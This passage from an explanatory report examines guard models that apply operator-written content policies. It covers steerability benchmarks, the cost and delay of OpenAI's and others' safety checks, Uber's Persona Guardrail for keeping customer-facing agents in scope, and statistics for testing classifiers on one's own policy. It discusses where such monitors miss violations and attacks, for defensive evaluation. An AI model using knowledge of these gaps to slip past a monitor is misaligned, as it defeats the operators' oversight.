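| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 81% |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 75% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.045 | 52% |

Neither announcement explains how Zentropi calculates the score or how many items the test has. Readers therefore can't treat a score of 0.766 as the share of correct verdicts or pairs, and the gap of 0.011 between GPT-5.4 and CoPE-B-S1 may not reflect a real difference. Zentropi also stands to benefit from a test on which its new model does well. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, says it is still working on how to compare models on policies that operators write themselves.

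The large differences are more believable because they agree with Song and colleagues' results. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 52% on Zentropi's new policies but almost no steerability, and its pair score on PolicyShiftBench is also low, at 1 or 2. It can find content that many policies forbid, but its decisions hardly change when a policy treats that content differently.

Zentropi's older model, CoPE-B-A4B, has the highest F1 in the table, but gpt-oss-120b scores higher on steerability. This result is informative partly because it is unfavorable to Zentropi, which trained CoPE-B-A4B on contradictory labels to teach it steerability, while gpt-oss-120b had no such training. Zentropi says it trained CoPE-B-S1 on more areas of safety, which may explain why steerability rose from 0.634 to 0.766. That would be consistent with PolicyShiftGuard's dependence on varied policies, but CoPE-B-S1 also has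 a different design, which may have contributed to the rise.

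## What deployed systems and operators' own tests show

A model that follows a written policy well may still be too expensive or too slow to run on every post, and OpenAI says its Safety Reasoner has this problem. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner judges. It also runs some checks asynchronously, so a user may see a response before the verdict arrives, though OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. Even with these measures, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

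OpenAI often deliberately launches a model with stricter policies and more compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice.

### How a first filter can hide failure on a new rule

Suppose the game forum runs a fixed-category classifier before a policy-reading one. The first classifier was tuned on familiar harms, and the forum then adds its rule against account trading. The percentages below are invented.

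| | Familiar violations | Violations of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the filter | 95% | 60% |
| Flagged by the second model, out of those it receives | 85% | 85% |
| Caught overall | 81% | 51% |

The second model applies the new rule as well as it applies the old ones, but the system misses almost half of the violations, and it would still miss 40% if the second model were perfect.

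The forum could easily overlook this. If it checks the second model's verdicts, it finds the usual 85%. It sees fewer flags than it should, but it has no record of how many violations to expect under a new rule.

A random audit of the posts that the filter did not forward is a weak check. Suppose the forum gets 100,000 posts, 200 of which break the new rule, and the filter forwards 5,000 posts, including 120 of the violations. The remaining 95,000 posts contain 80 violations, or about one in 1,200. An audit of 1,000 of those posts has a 43% chance of finding no violations.

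Collecting posts that are known to break the rule and running them through the filter alone takes much less work. If 30 out of 50 get through, the filter's true pass rate for such posts is probably between 46% and 72%. That range is wide, but it excludes a pass rate of 95%. The forum can then loosen the filter, or bypass it for the new rule until there are enough labels to retrain it.

### Cost and delay

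Decision models, which return scores without writing text, might make the filter unnecessary. Witteveen reports in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (2026) that TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and nothing for output, and quotes a typical delay of 70 to 500 milliseconds. At that price, checking a million 50-token posts against a 2,000-token policy would cost about $86.

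Ten policies of that length, with one call for each, would cost about $860. Zentropi calls this linear growth "brutal" for real-time screening and promotes its own one-pass model as the solution. But putting all ten policies into one prompt would still cost about $840 at Jev's price, because nearly all the tokens are policy text. When policies are long, processing the policy once and reusing the result saves more.

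In October 2026, Ponak and colleagues announced a guide to this choice from ROOST and Musubi. It advises operators to compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost at their scale, speed, and how easily they can steer the model when the policy changes. It also discusses when to pass content from a small model to a larger one and when a single model is better. The announcement promotes Musubi's PolicyLM as fast enough for live chat. A small model that reads the new rule could replace the forum's filter, but only if it gives the rule enough weight. Baseten's warning about PolicyLM-1B suggests that some small models do not.

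### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, give the most detailed account of a deployed system. They built the system at Uber to keep customer-facing AI agents within their intended jobs. Each agent has a list of the requests it may handle and the responses it may give, and the guard model checks every message against the list. The guard model has to block a bad message before the agent or the user receives it, so unlike some of OpenAI's checks, it cannot run asynchronously.

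The guard model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general-purpose model that outputs a single token for "allow" or "block". Uber also tried a fine-tuned classifier, which did well on the agents in its training data but did worse on new agents and after changes to an agent's list. This matches the pattern in the benchmarks, although for this comparison Pal and colleagues give only ratings such as "medium" and "high".

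For their main test, the team built a benchmark called PAGE, with 2,180 mostly synthetic messages for four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some of the violations are label flips, such as a request to book a hotel, which is fine for the travel agent but out of scope for the banking agent. The table covers 2,000 messages. About half are violations, which include attacks and harmless requests outside the agent's job.

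| Policy in the prompt | Accuracy | Violations approved | Out-of-scope messages caught | Permitted messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of what is allowed | 93.2% | 9.9% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised once | 95.9% | 4.7% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of what is forbidden | 71.2% | 49.0% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

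A general-purpose model can therefore apply a new policy about an agent's scope with about 96% accuracy if the policy is explicit. But the test favors the list of allowed requests, because the team based the labels on that list. The list of forbidden requests did poorly mostly because of what it left out, since a policy that bans known attacks gives a model no reason to block an unrelated request, such as one for a poem.

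Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of violations. They don't say how many messages these rates come from. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2% of violations, Uber would need to test it on at least 149 labeled violations if it missed none, and on more if it missed any.

The rates also depend on what users send. When Uber was choosing a model, it tested candidates on requests to one production agent. Qwen3-30B-A3B approved at least 99% of the legitimate requests, but also 5% of generic out-of-scope requests and 15% of generic attacks. The production rate of under 2% could still be right if real violations are usually more obvious or if Uber has since improved the policy.

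The system rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production prompts, before they reach the model. The rate of under 1% for blocked legitimate messages must exclude these prompts, unless most of them were illegitimate.

Speed was one reason for choosing this model. On one accelerator, with up to 50 requests a second, 90% of calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds. The instructions and policy make up about 93% of the input tokens, and the server reuses its stored processing of them. Smaller models were worse at recognizing legitimate requests, and Qwen2.5-3B approved only 49% to 67% of them.

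### How Uber revises a policy

Uber changes the policy far more often than the model. Software groups the known errors and proposes edits to a draft policy, but it can't change labels or approve its own proposals. The team then tests the draft on three pools of messages: clear cases that the model must still get right, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of real traffic. The team keeps near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign together, either in the messages used for revision or in those used for testing.

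After human review, the team runs the draft policy in shadow mode, which tests it on live traffic without affecting users. The team then applies it to a limited share of traffic and restores the old policy if results get worse.

A stronger model labels real traffic, judging each interaction without access to the guard model's verdict. People review the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Reviewers can catch a violation that both models miss only if it is in that sample, so the production error rates could be too low. Pal and colleagues do recognize that a disagreement between models, or between an old and a new policy, doesn't count as an error until someone has checked it.

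### How much the wording matters

One revision of Uber's lists cut the share of violations approved from 9.9% to 4.7%. The team wrote the revision after studying errors on the same messages, so some improvement was to be expected. But when they revised the lists using one half of PAGE and tested them on the other half, the share still fell from 11.0% to 4.8%. In a three-way split, a further revision lowered it from 5.1% to 2.7%, but each part had only about 330 violations, so the drop could be due to chance. All the parts share the same templates and text generator, so the revisions might help less on real users' messages.

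The team narrowed entries that were too broad and clarified the limits of each agent's job, so the revision changed the policy's meaning as well as its style. The result shows the value of a more precise policy, but not how much verdicts depend on wording alone.

Liao and colleagues found that models apply a rule more leniently when the prompt contains many other rules, even if the rule's text does not change. In one of their cases, a chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. gpt-oss-120b found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, but treated the advice as encouraging safety when the prompt contained 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard-120b from this model, so it may have the same problem, and users have reason to test for it.

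Clarifying the rules and further training the judging model both made the models more consistent. Asking them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Clarifying the rules is the obvious remedy for operators to try first because it requires no training.

To measure sensitivity to wording alone, an operator needs a rewrite that people have confirmed keeps the policy's meaning, like those of Weng and colleagues. The operator runs the classifier on the same posts under both versions and counts the verdicts that change. Comparing accuracy can miss these changes. If ten posts out of 200 go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the verdicts changed. Running one version twice shows how many verdicts change without any rewording.

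### Comparisons by vendors and users

Many of the published comparisons come from companies with an interest in the result. Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), which compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops guard models, but says it did the analysis independently. It tested specialist classifiers, moderation services and two gpt-oss models on three open datasets, and notes that there is no common standard for such evaluations. A ranking on open datasets may not hold for an operator's own rules.

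*Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) tests eight decision models on detecting hallucinations, evaluating language models and routing agents' requests. A model that does well on those tasks might still apply a content policy poorly.

Reports from users often give too little detail to interpret. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard quotes ROOST's chief technology officer, who found the model "skillful at understanding different policies", but gives no figures from ROOST's tests. ROOST had worked with OpenAI on the release. Google reports that its customer Musubi reached F1 scores of 90% to 95% in three pilots with Gemini models. Both companies benefit from that result, and how good the scores are depends on the share of violations in the pilots. If 85% of the posts were violations, flagging everything would give an F1 of 92%.

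A pilot score also doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost because the policy was new. Measuring that requires testing the same model on a familiar policy with comparable content. Companies may be less likely to publicize pilots that went badly.

ROOST and Musubi invited operators to test their own rules at a workshop on October 27, 2026. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) asked participants to bring rules on one topic and three to five examples to run through several open models. This is a good way to find rules that people and models read differently, but three to five examples are too few to measure accuracy. A model that is right only 55% of the time would get all five examples right in about one test in 20.

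### Measuring accuracy on one's own policy

A useful test needs a few hundred labeled posts. Policy teams typically start by labeling several hundred representative examples, according to PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*, which covers research from Meta. Two people should independently label at least part of the set, because their disagreements may point to an unclear rule instead of a weak classifier.

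If a classifier judges a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen posts correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a classifier scores 85% on 200 posts, the margin of error is 5 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many posts. The margin accounts only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or a sample that differs from future traffic.

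Recall is less certain than accuracy because it is measured only on the violations. If 40 of the 200 posts are violations and the classifier finds 34, its recall is also 85%, but the plausible range is 71% to 93%. Results for individual rules are even less certain, because 200 posts spread evenly over 12 rules leave about 17 for each, too few to tell 70% accuracy from 90%.

If 1% of the forum's posts break the policy, a random sample of 200 will include only about two violations. The forum therefore has to look for violations elsewhere, such as in user reports and moderators' past decisions. It should not rely on posts that the classifier has already flagged, because recall on those would be close to 100% however many violations the classifier misses.

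Suppose the forum collects 100 violations and 100 permitted posts, and the classifier flags 85 of the violations and five of the permitted posts. In 10,000 ordinary posts, it would then flag 85 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 permitted posts, for a precision of about 15%. But five false alarms in 100 posts are consistent with a true rate from 2% to 11%, which puts precision between 7% and 28% even if the 85% recall is exact. With 50 false alarms in 1,000 permitted posts, the range would narrow to between 12% and 18%. Collecting more permitted posts is usually the easiest way to improve the test, because they are so common.

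If the classifier returns a score, the operator also has to choose a threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) warns that people often keep the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Zentropi similarly says that calibration can't be universal because every platform has different data. The operator should choose the threshold on one part of the labeled posts and measure accuracy on the rest.

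Operators should compare two classifiers, or two versions of a policy, on the same posts. Only the posts where exactly one of them is right help show which is more accurate. Suppose one classifier scores 85% on 200 posts and another scores 81%, with only the first right on 14 posts and only the second right on six. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the operator shouldn't pay much more for the higher-scoring one.

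An operator that rewrites a rule to fix errors on its test posts needs different posts to measure the new version, because it has fitted the rule to the old ones. The forum could revise its rule on account trading using 100 posts and set aside another 100 until the wording is final. It should run the second 100 through the whole system, including any first filter, because testing only the policy-reading model would miss violations that never reach it.
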